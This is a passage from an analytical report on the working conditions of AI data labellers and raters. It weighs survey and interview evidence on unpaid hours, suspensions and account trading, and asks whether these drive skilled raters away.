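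Some people who share accounts aren't committing fraud. AlgorithmWatch notes that relatives have long shared accounts in online gig work. Posada's *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (2026), which draws on interviews with 38 data workers, describes a Venezuelan family who do this work. Infobae adds that the 13-year-old son of Rogelio, the former computing teacher, found the platforms first and earned 18 cents for a few hours of labelling.

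AlgorithmWatch's investigation proves that the trade exists, but its size is much harder to judge. One trader said he prepared ten false accounts a day. If he did so all year, he alone would add 3,650 accounts, equal to about 0.4% of the more than 900,000 freelancers on Outlier. Nobody outside the platforms knows how many such traders there are. Their claims are also unreliable, since another trader took $100 from the reporters for an account, asked for $50 more and never delivered it. Traded accounts could produce a larger share of labels than their share of all accounts, because someone who has paid for access probably works longer hours than a student earning pocket money.

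### A survey of American raters

The fullest survey of raters in the United States is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which organises workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. Between April and July 2025 they surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them. They tested the questions on union members, then posted the survey on social media and shared it through workers' networks. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize, and included content moderators and writers as well as people who compare answers.

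| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Median hourly wage | $15 |
| Median paid hours per week | 29 |
| Wait at least three hours a week for tasks | 66% |
| Get paid while no tasks are available | 30% |
| Get no pay for training | 26% (56% of independent contractors) |
| Get no pay for taking qualification tests | 53% |
| Find the standards for staying in good standing completely clear | 14% |
| Have had their access suspended | 31% |
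| Got no pay while suspended (of those suspended) | 88% |

The median figures come to $435 a week. Eight unpaid hours of waiting would lower the real rate from $15 to about $11.80 an hour. Only 22 respondents said they had worked out their hourly pay with waiting time included, and about 16 of them believed they had earned less than the minimum wage at some point.

More than half of the respondents who had a target time for each task said that it was often too short to do the task accurately. One Telus worker described having to check a three-hour video in five minutes, with no pay for extra time. A lab that saw only the resulting label might take this rater for Carl. But she would be careless because of the vendor's time limit and pay terms, and a new rater on the same terms would do no better.

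Some accounts describe vendors undermining their own screening. A biologist with a doctorate said the company had recruited people with advanced degrees but, apart from one task, had given them the same work as everybody else. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business said that a reviewer without it had marked the work down, and that managers preferred to have people do more tasks to raise their average than to handle an appeal. If vendors score experts this way, their records will show some of their best raters as mediocre.

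Vendors may also be responsible for some of the chatbot-written labels that labs worry about. Andrew Lauzon, a union member who rates AI answers at GlobalLogic for Google, said in an interview quoted in the survey report that raters who didn't know something were told to ask Google's Gemini instead of doing their own research. Employers on Prolific routinely approved AI help too, so a lab that finds a chatbot's errors in its labels can't assume that the raters were cheating.

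The percentages are weak evidence about raters in general, mainly because of how people came to take part. If only 10% of all raters had ever been suspended, but they were four times as likely as the others to answer a union's survey, then 0.4/(0.4 + 0.9), or 31%, of respondents would report a suspension, which matches the survey's result. The true share could also be higher than 31% if people who had lost their accounts no longer saw the workers' groups where the survey circulated. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The report states that 87% of respondents regularly get tasks they have no adequate training for, but the answers it lists add up to 83%, and 37 of those points come from people who said this happens "sometimes", at least once a month.

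A few percentages from such a sample are still useful. If over half of 160 motivated respondents took qualification tests without pay, unpaid testing is clearly an established practice at some vendors.

### Unpaid tasks and sudden endings

Interviews show how data workers can end up earning less than the advertised rate. For AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, published in August 2025, two reporters contacted over 200 data workers on four continents and interviewed more than 50. John, from Brighton in England, rated answers for Outlier at $15 an hour. In three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, some of it for projects that never started, so he actually earned about $11.25 an hour. A teacher in the United States with a doctorate spent two hours reworking a document and stood to be paid nothing because one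 fault remained when the time limit expired.

circe, in *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, describes a student of mathematics and philosophy who wrote problems for Outlier because it paid better than tutoring. The advertised rate was $50 an hour, but half his tasks were reviews of other people's problems at $25, so he averaged about $37.50 if both kinds took equally long. If the AI solved one of his problems quickly, the platform deemed it too easy and paid nothing. This rule does some screening, since a good mathematician is more likely to write a problem that defeats the model. But as models improve, even good mathematicians will go unpaid more often, and the rule will start to drive them away. Outlier eventually closed the student's account without saying what he had done wrong.

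Pay can also fall from one contract to the next. According to Infobae, the journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers, and almost all of them described growing demands, less time per task and falling pay. One designer labelled videos for Meta at $21 an hour until the project ended, and a few days later it reappeared under another name at $16.

bianet's *Humans in the machine* follows the communications expert, whom it calls Victoria, after the client had cut the time allowed per task. The project's workforce tripled at about the same time. Tasks disappeared within seconds, and she went from billing 20 hours a week to three hours in her last two weeks combined. She left to look for consulting work. Another expert, Deniz, spent two years in a team of 30 rating for the Russian company Yandex, until an email told them all that the project was over. His team leaders had two years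 of evidence about who was good, and unless Yandex hires the same people again, that evidence is worth nothing to it.

These people chose to talk to reporters, so their experiences may be unusually bad. Contracts are better evidence of how far a practice could extend, since the same terms apply to everyone who signs them. Outlier's terms, which match the 2021 terms of Remotasks, let it close an account immediately, without notice and for any reason. Every rater who signs them is therefore exposed to sudden dismissal, but the terms don't show how many have experienced it. Okinyi and Oyange (2026) used European data-protection law to obtain employment contracts and confidentiality agreements that companies in Kenya and Nigeria had never given to their content moderators. But four raters who asked Outlier for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026 got no answer, according to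 noyb's complaints.

Court cases have not established the facts either. Scale and its co-defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses in California, but denied breaking the law. As of 17 November 2026, the judge had not ruled on final approval. A separate suit in Texas alleges that Mercor sets its experts' rates, monitors their screens and has deducted hours before paying them.

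### Who would leave

No published study has compared the work of raters who left over such terms with the work of those who stayed, so it is only an inference that unpaid hours and sudden endings cause adverse selection. The mechanism is simple, though. Suppose a vendor advertises $50 an hour to the skilled and unskilled raters of the lemons example, who can earn $40 and $12 elsewhere. If a quarter of the time goes unpaid, as John's did, the job pays $37.50 an hour. The skilled raters leave once they notice, and the unskilled ones stay. The vendor might not see why, since its advertised rate still looks generous. Field evidence that online workers quit over pay cuts makes it plausible that the skilled raters would leave.

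Suspensions could have a similar effect. If 50 of every 1,000 raters cheat, and an automated check flags 90% of the cheats and 10% of the honest raters, then suspending everyone flagged would shut out 45 cheats and 95 honest raters. One former Outlier worker waited three months without pay before a manager had the account restored, and concluded that an automatic flag was the only reason for the suspension. An honest rater with other offers is unlikely to wait that long, but a cheat with several accounts can keep working on the ones that weren't suspended.

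The vendors say they explain so little because details would help scammers. Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk, objects that this punishes good people to punish bad ones. She is probably right that it hurts good raters, because a rater who doesn't know why her work failed can't improve it, and one with better options has little reason to keep guessing.

But people with good alternatives don't always have good judgment, as the experiment in Malawi showed for a different kind of work. In the American survey, 34% of respondents reported a disability, and others cared for children or relatives. Many valued the job because they could do it from home at hours they chose. Such people may stay in the job despite poor terms for reasons unrelated to skill.

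John and Victoria both left for something better, as the inference predicts, while the mathematics student and Deniz lost work they had wanted to keep. Four cases are too few to show which is more common. A survey like the union's can't show it either, because it mostly reaches people who are still doing the work, and those who left for better jobs have the least reason to keep reading raters' forums.
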